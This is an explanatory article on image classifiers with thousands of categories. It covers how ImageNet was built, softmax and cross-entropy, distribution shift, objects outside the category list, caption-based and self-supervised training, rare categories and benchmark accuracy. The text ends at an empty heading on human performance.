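# Image classifiers with thousands of categories and their use where errors can cause harm

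## What is a model that recognises thousands of categories?

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and assigns it to one of a fixed set of categories. The set can be as small as "cat" and "dog". Large classifiers choose among a thousand categories or more, from king penguins to container ships, and people use them to sort photo albums, identify plants, read medical scans and watch the road ahead of a car. A mistake in sorting photos does little harm, but a mistake on the road can do a great deal. Nearly all of these models are neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on millions of adjustable numbers (parameters), which a training procedure sets using example images. Each example has a label, the category that people recorded as correct.

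### From picture to probabilities

The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. It outputs one score per category. These scores can be large or negative, so they are not yet probabilities. The usual last step is the softmax function, which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) breaks into three operations: raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, adding up the results, and dividing each result by the total.

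probability of a category = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all categories

Suppose a classifier gives the categories dog, cat and rooster scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.67 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.09 for rooster. The classifier's answer is "dog", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer, is 0.67. This arithmetic does not guarantee that answers with a confidence of 0.67 are right 67% of the time.

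Softmax never changes the ranking of the scores, and the probabilities it produces depend only on the differences between them. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 produce the same three probabilities as scores of 2, 1 and 0. This matters for objects that belong to none of the categories.

A classifier with 1,000 categories does the same calculation with 1,000 scores. The part of the network before the scoring layer, called the encoder, turns the image into a list of numbers called the embedding. The scoring layer then computes each category's score as a weighted sum of those numbers. A well-trained encoder produces similar embeddings for pictures of similar things, even when their pixels have little in common.

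### Boxes, outlines and sentences

A single name for an image is often not enough, because a picture of a street may contain forty objects and a driver needs to know where they are. Detection finds every object of the target categories, draws a box around each and names it. Segmentation labels each pixel, for example as part of the road or part of a cyclist. A multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images, responds in free text, so it can describe a scene or answer a question about it without a fixed list of names.

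The more precisely a model locates objects in an image, the fewer categories it has usually recognised, because people have to draw the boxes and outlines on the training images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest with 1,000 categories for classification but only 200 for detection. COCO, a dataset from the same period with hand-drawn outlines around 2.5 million objects, had 91.

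These systems often share an encoder with classifiers. A developer can take a trained classifier, remove its scoring layer and attach new layers that predict boxes, or a category for every pixel. In a multimodal model, a connecting layer converts the encoder's output into the kind of number lists that the language model uses for words, although many of these encoders were trained on captioned images rather than category labels. A developer can also keep the encoder frozen, or unchanged, and train only the new layers. *Frozen Feature Augmentation for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) trained a light pooling layer and a classification layer on top of a frozen encoder, using one to 25 images per category. This approach greatly reduces the labelled data needed, but the new system inherits the encoder's weaknesses. If the encoder gives two species of mushroom nearly the same embedding, the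 layers above it have little information for distinguishing them.

### How ImageNet was built

Most of this work grew out of *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), a collection of pictures that took its categories from WordNet. WordNet is a database of English that groups synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a tree, so that "husky" sits under "working dog", "dog" and eventually "mammal". The plan was to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun concepts with 500 to 1,000 images each.

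The team entered the words for each category into several image search engines in English, Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one result in ten was accurate, so they collected an average of more than 10,000 candidate images per category and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to sort them. Workers saw candidate images with a definition of the category and marked the ones that contained it. Several people voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes. Two "yes" votes and no "no" votes gave 97% confidence that an image showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat.

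An independent check of 80 categories found 99.7% of the images correct. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out that this check was limited because workers only confirmed or rejected a proposed name and never saw the alternatives. A worker who would have picked a closely related category if offered it could easily click "yes", which is one source of the label errors that later audits found.

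By 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. The annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of these categories, none of which contains another. It had about 1.28 million images for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a model during development) and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers drew the first list of categories at random and removed obscure entries. They then dropped categories that were hard to put a box around, such as "New Zealand beach", and in 2012 swapped in 90 dog breeds to test fine distinctions.

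The 1,000 categories are an odd selection. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, counts 118 dog breeds among them and only three kinds of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. A model's score therefore depends partly on how well it tells dog breeds apart.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the model's first choice matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the model's five most probable categories. The corresponding error rates are 100% minus these figures.

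The contest allowed five guesses because each image carried only one label. Russakovsky and colleagues explained that a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and nothing in the image would show which of the two the label named. They also tried a score based on distance in the WordNet tree, which penalised confusing two dog breeds less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. This score ranked the contestants in the same order as top-1 and top-5, so from 2012 they used only top-5.

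None of these measures accounts for harm. An edible mushroom and a deadly one can be close together in a tree of nouns, so confusing them can count as a small error. When one category is dangerous, sensitivity and specificity are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag.

Suppose an app checks 1,000 mushroom photographs, of which 50 show death caps and 950 show harmless mushrooms. It flags 45 of the death caps, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also flags 95 of the harmless mushrooms, so its specificity is 90% too. Only 45 of its 140 warnings, about a third, are correct. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but an app that never gave a warning would score 95%.

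### The turning point of 2012

In the contest's first two years, the winners had top-5 error rates of about 28% and 26%. Their programs measured edges, textures and colours using rules that researchers had designed by hand, and learned only how to match those measurements to categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network that learned every step from pixels to category names. The network, now known as AlexNet, won with a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes the model.

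AlexNet had eight layers with 60 million parameters. The first five layers were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. The 15.3% error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole of ImageNet. A single network had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won the competition easily.

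Its last hidden layer produced an embedding of 4,096 numbers. To test what those numbers captured, the team looked up the training images whose embeddings were closest to that of each test picture. For pictures of elephants, the closest images showed other elephants in quite different poses, although the images were not alike pixel by pixel.

Nearly every entrant in 2013 used a network of this type. In 2017, the contest's final year, the winner's top-5 error was about 2.3%, and the organisers retired the task as solved.

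### Longer lists

A thousand categories is no longer a large number for an image classifier. The lists below differ in length, in what they name, and in who confirms that the labels are correct.

| List | Categories | Images | What it names | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet contest set | 1,000 | 1.28 million for training | Objects and animals, many of them dogs | Votes of paid crowd workers |
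| ImageNet-21k | 21,841 | 14.2 million | Nouns at every level of WordNet | Votes of paid crowd workers |
| JFT-300M | 18,291 | 300 million | Mixed, including 5,720 types of vehicle | Automatic, from web signals |
| JFT-3B | 29,593 | Nearly 3 billion | Mixed | Semi-automatic |
| iNat2021 | 10,000 | 2.7 million for training | Species | Volunteer naturalists |

ImageNet-21k is the full collection, but its category count overstates how many categories are usable, since thousands of them have hardly any images. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) removed the unusable categories, which left 11,221, about half, and lost only 13% of the images.

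JFT is Google's in-house collection, and outsiders cannot inspect it. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017) estimated that roughly 20% of the labels in JFT's 300-million-image version were wrong. The larger version used in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) also has noisy labels, which its makers accepted to get more images.

Species lists differ from other category lists because biologists define the categories and many species look alike. People also photograph some species more often than others. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (2017) deliberately kept that imbalance, whereas earlier datasets had evened out the number of images per category. *Benchmarking Representation Learning for Natural World Image Collections* (2021), which introduced iNat2021, split training from test images by date, so that a model trained on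 older photographs had to identify newer ones, which is closer to real use than a random split.

The longest of these lists, which is in daily use, belongs to iNaturalist, a website and app where volunteers post and identify photographs of wild organisms. In January 2026 its model covered 112,613 taxa (mostly species, with some genera and families), according to iNaturalist's *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026). iNaturalist announced about 1,300 more in May. It adds a taxon once it has around 100 photos from 60 observations, so even a list this long omits organisms that few people have photographed, and those organisms can still be harmful.

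### When the world differs from the training data

A model's accuracy figure describes its performance on images like those in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is used on. *Dive into Deep Learning* defines the three forms of distribution shift in terms of an image x and its label y.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the correct label for any given image, described by P(y | x), stays the same. This happens when a model that learned cats and dogs from photographs is given cartoons of them. The labels still apply, but its training images included no drawings.

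Label shift occurs when the proportions of the categories, P(y), change but the appearance of each category, P(x | y), stays the same. Illnesses are the standard example, since they become more or less common while their symptoms stay the same. Suppose a pattern of red spots appears in 60% of photographs of chickenpox and 20% of photographs of insect bites. If the training set had equal numbers of both, a picture with that pattern has a 75% probability of being chickenpox. In a summer with nine cases of bites for every case of chickenpox, that probability falls to 25%, and insect bites become the more likely answer. A clinic that knows the new proportions can correct for them without retraining the model.

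Concept shift is a change in what the labels mean, so that P(y | x) changes. For example, the right name for a picture of a soft drink is "soda" in one part of the United States and "pop" or "coke" in another. Revisions to diagnostic criteria can also change the correct label. Unlabelled pictures from the new setting can show a shift from photographs to cartoons, but not a change in meaning. If everyone started calling cats "dogs", the pictures would stay the same, so detecting the change would require new labels.

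Objects of a new category don't fit neatly into this scheme, and papers describe them differently. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) counts them as a change in the images, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses a new category as an example of label shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses a separate term, "semantic shift". A picture of such an object is one kind of out-of-distribution image, which is an image of a type that is absent or very rare in the training data.

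### Objects outside the list

For a classifier with a fixed list, a new category is a worse problem than a hard picture of a listed category, because the list contains no correct answer. The king penguin is the only penguin on the ImageNet contest list, so the best label a model using that list can give an Adélie penguin is "king penguin". The model must label a photograph of a nurse as a groom, a baseball player, a scuba diver or some object in the scene.

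Softmax makes this harder to notice because its probabilities always add up to one across the listed categories, leaving nothing for "something else". Suppose the three-way classifier for dogs, cats and roosters receives an image of a toaster and produces scores of −8, −9 and −10. These differ by the same amounts as 2, 1 and 0, so the output is again "dog" with a confidence of 0.67. The low scores were a hint that no category fitted, but the division in softmax removed it.

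Three methods partly solve the problem of images that belong to no listed category. *Scaling Vision Transformers* trained models on JFT-3B with a separate yes-or-no probability for each category, so the answer can be "no" for all of them. A developer can also add a "none of these" category, but the model has to learn it from examples, and no set of examples covers everything that is not on the list. The third method is abstention, where the model passes the case to a person instead of answering. If it abstains only when its confidence is low, it will still classify the toaster whenever the threshold is below 0.67.

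## How are these models trained?

Training starts from a network whose parameters are random numbers, so its first outputs are no better than guesses. A program feeds the network example images, computes a number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are bad, and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss. Large models go through hundreds of thousands of these steps. Models differ mainly in what defines a good output during training: labels that people checked, labels that software assigned, captions from the web, or only the images themselves.

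### Learning from labelled images

The standard loss for labelled images is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct category. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a text on models that combine vision and language, writes it for an image I with label y:

loss = −log p(y | I)

Softmax turns the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and rooster into probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The loss is 0.41 if the label is "dog", 1.41 if it is "cat" and 2.41 if it is "rooster". The loss approaches zero as the correct category's probability approaches one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 categories has a loss of 6.9.

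Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each score, which shows which way to move that score. The slope is the probability minus one for the correct category and the probability itself for every other category. With the label "dog", subtracting the slope from each score raises the dog score by 0.335 and lowers the other two by 0.245 and 0.090. The probability of "dog" rises to 0.77 and the loss falls to 0.26. In a real network the scores depend on millions of parameters, so the program works backwards through the layers to find how much each parameter affected the loss (backpropagation). It averages the results over a batch of images before changing the parameters.

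### How the network processes an image

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, often three pixels by three, across the image and computes a weighted sum for each grid at each position. One grid may respond to vertical edges and another to a change from green to brown. The next layer does the same with the first layer's outputs, and the network shrinks the map of outputs as it goes, so numbers in later layers depend on larger regions of the image. Averaging the last map over all positions gives the embedding.

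*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a sequence, much as a language model treats words. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a large example, Google's ViT-22B, which divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches. The network converts each patch's 588 colour values into a list of 6,144 numbers, then adds numbers that encode the patch's position. The patches then pass through 48 layers. In each layer, attention compares every patch with every other, turns the comparisons into weights with a softmax, and uses those weights to mix information between patches. A small network also processes each patch separately.

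Attention lets a transformer combine information from distant patches, such as one showing an ear and one showing a tail, in its first layer, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers to connect distant regions. Convolutional networks have built-in assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together. Transformers have fewer of these assumptions, so they need more training examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues got their strong results after first training on large datasets.

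### Altering the training images

Augmentation changes training images at random while keeping their labels. A program might crop a picture, mirror it or make it darker, so the network rarely receives the same pixels twice and gains less from memorising particular photographs. Each change is suitable only if the image's label stays correct afterwards. A mirrored penguin is still a penguin, but mirroring a sign for a left bend turns it into a sign for a right bend, so the original label becomes wrong.

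Augmentation still helps when a model is trained on billions of images. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder at Meta on 2.3 billion captioned images. Adding heavy cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and mirroring raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual positions and places.

### Pretraining on noisy labels

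People can check a million labels but not several billion, so developers often train a model first on a huge collection with rough labels (pretraining) and then adapt it with a smaller, cleaner set. ViT-22B's pretraining used about 4 billion images from Google's JFT collection, with labels that software had largely assigned from a set of 30,000. Training took 177,000 steps of about 65,000 images each, or roughly three passes through the collection. Random label errors partly cancel out over so many images, but the model learns systematic ones, such as one species filed under another's name.

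An image in JFT can have several labels at once, so Djolonga and colleagues also used separate yes-or-no probabilities instead of softmax, computing each with the sigmoid function:

σ(score) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−score))

The loss is the sum of −log σ(score) for every label that applies and −log(1 − σ(score)) for every label that does not. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 now give probabilities of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. These need not add up to one, so an image can be labelled both "dog" and "animal".

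Developers commonly adapt the pretrained model in one of two ways. Fine-tuning adds a new scoring layer and continues training all the model's parameters on the new labels, usually in small steps. A linear probe keeps the encoder frozen and trains only the scoring layer. For ViT-22B and the 1,000 ImageNet categories, that layer has about 6 million weights, compared with 22 billion frozen parameters. Researchers also use linear probes to measure what an embedding contains, because a single weighted sum per category can only use distinctions the encoder has already made.

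Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy than a linear probe. One of the smaller Google models, with 3.9 billion parameters, reached 89.3% on ImageNet with a linear probe and 90.9% after fine-tuning, which also used larger images. The gain was bigger on ImageNet than on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

### Learning from captions

A classifier trained on a fixed list of labels learns only the names on that list. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) presented an alternative called CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. The researchers collected pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per term, so that popular subjects would not dominate the data.

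An early attempt trained a model to predict each caption word by word. This was slow because people can describe the same photograph in many ways. Training the model only to match each caption in a batch to its image worked far better. This method is called contrastive training.

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings of the same length. For a batch of 32,768 pairs, the program computes the similarity between every image and every caption. It then applies softmax and cross-entropy to each image, treating the captions as the categories and the image's own caption as the correct one. With s(i, j) for the similarity of image i and caption j, the loss for image i is:

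loss = −log [exp(s(i, i) ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(s(i, j) ÷ τ) over all captions j]

The program repeats this for each caption, with the images as categories, and averages the two losses. The temperature τ, which the model learns during training, sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the probabilities. In a batch of three, an image might have a similarity of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 with the other two. At CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07, the correct caption gets a probability of 0.68 and the loss is 0.39. At 0.01, the lowest temperature allowed, the probability exceeds 0.999.

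The wrong pairings, called negatives, determine how much the model learns. Telling a penguin from a lorry takes little detail, but a large batch probably also contains other birds, which are harder to tell from a penguin. Bolya and colleagues doubled the batch from about 32,000 to 64,000 pairs and gained 0.6 points on ImageNet. The same change doubled the number of examples processed, so batch size may not explain the whole gain. Some negatives are false. If a batch contains pictures of two king penguins, the loss treats the caption of one as wrong for the other.

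*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Google DeepMind encoders trained to classify each image-caption combination separately as a match or a mismatch. The loss is −log σ(z) for a match and −log σ(−z) for a mismatch, where z is the similarity after learned scaling and shifting. A batch of 32,000 true pairs gives about a billion combinations to classify. Matching whole images to whole captions teaches little about where things are, so training also included writing captions and predicting the box around a described object. Tschannen and colleagues discarded the text-writing component afterwards.

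### Category names as a classifier

The text encoder lets a user build a classifier without labelled images of its categories, which is called zero-shot classification. To tell penguins apart, the user writes a phrase for each species, such as "a photo of a king penguin" or "a photo of an Adélie penguin", and can add a species by writing another phrase. The text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding, and these embeddings serve as the weights of a scoring layer. The image encoder then turns a new photograph into an embedding, and the program compares it with each phrase's embedding and applies softmax to the scores.

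CLIP reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way. That matched ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network trained on all 1.28 million labelled images.

CLIP's accuracy depends on how the category names are worded. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for the bird and the construction machine called a crane, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Putting each category name into the phrase "a photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 phrasings raised it by another 3.5 points.

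Across 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP did about as well on average as a linear probe trained on four labelled images per category with the same encoder. Radford and colleagues explain that a single picture can illustrate several concepts. A photograph of a penguin on ice could be an example of "penguin", "bird" or "ice", and a name specifies which one is meant. But a name helps only if the training captions linked it to the right kind of picture. CLIP was weak at recognising German traffic signs, satellite images and tumours in lymph nodes. With softmax, the classifier still has to choose one of the supplied names.

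### Learning from images alone

Captions omit most of what a picture contains, and many scientific images have none. Self-supervised training uses a task derived from the images themselves, so it needs no captions. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a vision transformer with 6.7 billion parameters trained this way at Meta.

The method runs two versions of the same network, called the student and the teacher. From each image, a program cuts two large crops and eight small ones. The teacher processes the large crops and the student processes all of them. During training each network ends in a temporary layer that scores about 256,000 prototypes, which act as categories without names. The loss is cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities in place of a label:

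loss = −sum of [teacher's probability × log(student's probability)] over all prototypes

The student network receives a small crop of a beak and must reproduce the teacher network's output for most of the bird, so its embedding must capture which parts go together. Training directly adjusts only the student's parameters, and the teacher's are a slowly updated average of them.

The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every image, a failure known as collapse. DINOv3 prevents this by balancing the use of the prototypes across each batch and by adding a loss term that pushes embeddings apart. The student also learns to predict the teacher's output for some patches that are hidden from it. During long training, classification kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps the embeddings of individual patches became less useful for segmentation. Siméoni and colleagues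 fixed this by keeping the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

This loss uses no labels, but human choices still shaped the data. From 17 billion public Instagram images, the team selected 1.7 billion that covered many subjects evenly, and added images resembling those in existing research datasets. Unlabelled ImageNet pictures made up a tenth of the training batches. In a shorter test run, linear-probe accuracy on the 10,000 species of iNat2021 was 87.0% with this selection, compared with 70.1% with randomly chosen images.

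The finished encoder produces embeddings but not category names. A linear probe trained on ImageNet's labels reached 88.4% accuracy, within one percentage point of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. Siméoni and colleagues also trained a text encoder to match the frozen image encoder, making zero-shot classification possible.

Most devices cannot run a model of this size, so the team trained smaller "student" models, with 21 million to 800 million parameters, to reproduce the outputs of the large network, which served as a fixed "teacher". This is called distillation. *GRAFT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended it to several teachers, adding the abilities of one encoder after another to a single student.

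### Names that contain other names

ImageNet's 1,000 contest categories are mutually exclusive, but longer lists can contain overlapping categories. In ImageNet-21k, one photograph of a cow has the label "cow" and another has the label "animal". Training with softmax and cross-entropy then penalises the model for answering "cow" for the second photograph, even though that answer is correct.

*ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* used the WordNet tree to fill in missing labels, so that a swan is also labelled an aquatic bird, a bird, a vertebrate and an animal. Treating the 11,221 remaining categories as separate yes-or-no questions gave worse results on later tasks than the original single labels, despite the extra information. Nearly all the answers were "no", and broad categories such as "animal" appeared far more often than specific ones. A separate softmax for each of the tree's 11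 levels worked best. A picture labelled only "animal" then trains only the top level, and smaller weights for the broad levels keep them from dominating.

ViT-22B used the yes-or-no approach with 30,000 labels and still became a strong encoder, so the method's weakness on ImageNet-21k may not carry over to much larger datasets. None of these studies compares the two approaches under equal conditions at JFT's scale.

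A longer list of categories also needs a larger scoring layer, with one weight per category for each number in the embedding. For ViT-22B, this layer has about 184 million weights, less than 1% of the model. The share is larger in small models. A common encoder size has 86 million parameters and embeddings of 768 numbers, and a scoring layer for iNaturalist's 112,613 taxa would add another 86 million weights. Each training step also computes a score for every category for each image in the batch, about 2 billion scores for ViT-22B. CLIP has no fixed scoring layer because its text encoder produces the weights as needed.

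### Categories with few examples

The cleaned version of ImageNet-21k leaves out every category with fewer than 500 images. This doesn't help when the rare category is the important one, such as an unusual disease or a poisonous species. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) explains why ordinary training neglects rare categories. Common categories supply most of the images in each batch, so they cause most of the parameter changes and the model comes to favour them. Its overall accuracy can be high even when it fails on a large share of the categories.

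Re-weighting multiplies the loss of each image by a number that is larger for rarer categories. With 990 photographs of a common mushroom and 10 of a rare one, dividing each photograph's loss by the number of photographs in its category gives each rare photograph 99 times the weight of a common one. The two categories then have equal influence, but the model still learns the rare mushroom from only ten photographs and can memorise their backgrounds.

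Balanced Softmax puts the category counts, n, into the probabilities during training:

probability of category y = n(y) × exp(score of y) ÷ sum of n(j) × exp(score of j) over all categories j

If both mushrooms have the same score, the rare one gets a probability of only 0.01, and a photograph of it produces a loss of 4.6. Training has to raise the rare mushroom's score a long way to reduce that loss. When the model is in use, the program compares the scores without the counts, so the rare mushroom keeps the increase. A closely related method, logit adjustment, adds the logarithm of each category's frequency to its score. Both methods correct for label shift to a setting where all categories are equally common. If the rare mushroom is also rare where people use the model, the correction will produce more false alarms.

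Terven and colleagues added a second stage, in which they froze the encoder and retrained only the scoring layer on batches with equal numbers of images per category. On a version of ImageNet with deliberately uneven counts, accuracy on rare categories rose by 6.9 points, though overall accuracy fell somewhat. The encoder had evidently captured differences that the scoring layer was not using. On a smaller dataset, inventing extra examples near the boundaries between categories cut accuracy on rare categories by about four points compared with retraining alone. This was probably because the categories closest to a rare one were often common, and the invented examples ended up near them.

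The number of images in a category is also an imperfect guide to whether that category needs help. *TARS* (2026) found that error rates do not rise steadily as categories have fewer images, so its method sets each category's weight by multiplying its rarity by its measured error.

Uneven training data also causes problems for pretrained models. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that heavy fine-tuning on uneven data distorted a pretrained encoder's embeddings, and that changing only a few parameters worked better. *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning multimodal models on uneven data also suppresses rare categories, although a differently worded prompt recovers some of the lost accuracy. In medicine, even light fine-tuning may not be enough.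 *SciLT* (2026) studied images of blood cells, skin lesions and chest X-rays, and found that adapting general-purpose encoders brought only limited benefits because these images differ greatly from the pretraining data.

### What scale has bought

The largest training runs now process tens of billions of examples, counting repeats.

| System | Training signal | Images | Examples processed | Parameters of best image encoder |
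|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (2021) | Captions | 400 million | 12.8 billion | 0.3 billion |
| ViT-22B (2023) | Semi-automatic labels | About 4 billion | About 11.5 billion | 21.7 billion |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | Captions and added tasks | 10 billion | 40 billion | 1 billion |
| DINOv3 (2026) | Images alone | 1.7 billion | About 4 billion | 6.7 billion |

Larger models need fewer labelled images to learn a new task. In *Scaling Vision Transformers*, a model with 2 billion parameters reached 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet with ten labelled images per category, less than 1% of the usual training set. *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) reached 82.8% with five images per category, using a 14.7-billion-parameter model that saves computation by using only some of its parameters for each image patch.

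Making the largest models bigger now barely improves their accuracy on ImageNet. In linear-probe tests by Djolonga and colleagues, going from 86 million to 1.8 billion parameters raised accuracy from 84.2% to 89.0%, but a further twelvefold increase, to ViT-22B, added only half a percentage point. That twelvefold increase raised accuracy on ObjectNet by nearly five points, so the larger model improved more than its ImageNet score alone suggests.

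### When a better ImageNet score does not help

Several studies from 2026 show that making part of a model bigger, or raising its ImageNet score, does not always improve the system that uses it. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) compares models trained with every combination of five image encoders and six text encoders. For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy fell once the text encoder passed a certain size, while linear-probe accuracy kept rising or levelled off. The large text encoders were fitting the training captions too closely, and stronger weight decay on the text encoder, which pulls its parameters towards zero during training, fixed this. These models trained on only 3 million or 12 million image-text pairs, so the effect may be weaker with the billions used for SigLIP 2.

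*LeVLJEPA* (Kuhn, Serra and colleagues, 2026) removed negatives from caption training. The model predicts the caption's embedding from the image's embedding and vice versa, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. Each prediction error adjusts only the encoder making the prediction and leaves the target fixed. An added term keeps the embeddings spread out. Without these measures, the model collapses. After training on 92 million pairs, it matched CLIP-style and SigLIP-style models on linear probes but trailed them on zero-shot classification. But when used as the frozen encoder of a multimodal model, it gave the most accurate answers on all three question-answering tests.

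A likely reason is that zero-shot classification uses one embedding for the whole image, while a multimodal model usually uses the embeddings of all the patches. Bolya and colleagues found that Perception Encoder's best features for language tasks were in its middle layers rather than at the output, which is consistent with this explanation.

In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested whether encoders with higher ImageNet accuracy produce better multimodal models. They built multimodal models from scratch on the same data, with and without separate pretraining of the encoder. More pretraining raised the encoder's ImageNet accuracy but did not improve the finished model's average score on 16 visual question-answering benchmarks, even when they ignored the compute used for pretraining. An encoder trained from scratch together with the language model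 did just as well. Removing the encoder lowered the scores, especially for reading text and charts. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, charts and visual reasoning, so they do not show whether pretraining would help a multimodal model tell thousands of similar species apart.

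## How accurate are they on the standard benchmarks?

The best image classifiers pick the labelled category for about 91% of ImageNet's validation photographs. AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, scored below 60%. Most of the rise came before 2021, and the top score has hardly moved since 2022. Many of the remaining errors are due to faulty labels, so a gain of one more percentage point on ImageNet is now weak evidence that a model recognises things better.

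### From 56% to 91%

The contest ranked entrants by top-5 error, but researchers now usually report top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, 50 for each of the 1,000 categories.

| Model | Year | Top-1 accuracy | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.5% | ImageNet only |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 69.8% | ImageNet only |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 76.1% | ImageNet only |
| NoisyStudent | 2019 | 88.4% | ImageNet and others |
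| Meta Pseudo Labels | 2020 | 90.2% | ImageNet and others |
| CoCa | 2022 | 91.0% | ImageNet and others |
| BASIC-L | 2023 | 91.1% | ImageNet and others |
| ViT-5 | 2026 | 86.0% | ImageNet only |
| Xray-Visual | 2026 | 89.3% | ImageNet and others |

The scores for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 come from *MAPS* (2026), which tested copies of older models from the software library TorchVision. OpenCodePapers, a public leaderboard, lists the scores for NoisyStudent, Meta Pseudo Labels and CoCa.

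*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) introduced a new rule for adjusting a network's parameters. Fine-tuning BASIC-L with this rule beat the previous best score by 0.1 percentage points, or 50 photographs. A lead that small may be luck, because a score near 91% could easily shift by a quarter of a point in either direction on a fresh sample of 50,000 similar photographs.

*OmniVec* (2023) reports 92.4%, well above the other results, for a model trained on images, video, sound, text and 3D data together, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary vision transformer of similar size. Its successor, OmniVec2, is listed on OpenCodePapers at only 89.3%.

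The 2026 models in the table do not reach 91% either. *Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes encoders that Meta trained on billions of pictures from Facebook and Instagram. The version trained only on images reached 89.3% with a linear probe, and fine-tuning the whole model would probably add a point or so. A version trained on images and videos reached 88.1%. *ViT-5* (2026) reached 86.0% using only ImageNet's training images, while OpenCodePapers lists a 2022 model at 86.7% under the same restriction. Another leaderboard, Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026), still had CoCa in first place in May 2026.

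### Species that look alike

ImageNet scores are a poor guide to performance on long lists of similar species. With linear probes, the encoders DINOv3, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 score within one point of each other on ImageNet, at 88.4%, 89.3% and 89.1%. On the 10,000 species of iNat2021, they score 89.8%, 87.0% and 82.7%. SigLIP 2 scores slightly higher than DINOv3 on ImageNet but misidentifies about 17 in 100 species photographs, compared with about 10 for DINOv3.

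DINOv3 learned from images alone, while SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder learned from captions, which rarely mention the small markings that separate species. That may explain part of the gap but can't explain all of it, because Perception Encoder does much better than SigLIP 2 and is a point ahead of DINOv3 on the 2018 edition of the same dataset. Fine-tuning can raise species scores further, and OmniVec reached 93.8% on the 2018 edition.

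Even at 89.8% accuracy, the classifier misnames about one photograph in ten. The score also covers only photographs of species on the classifier's list, and a person out walking may photograph a species that isn't on it.

### How well people do

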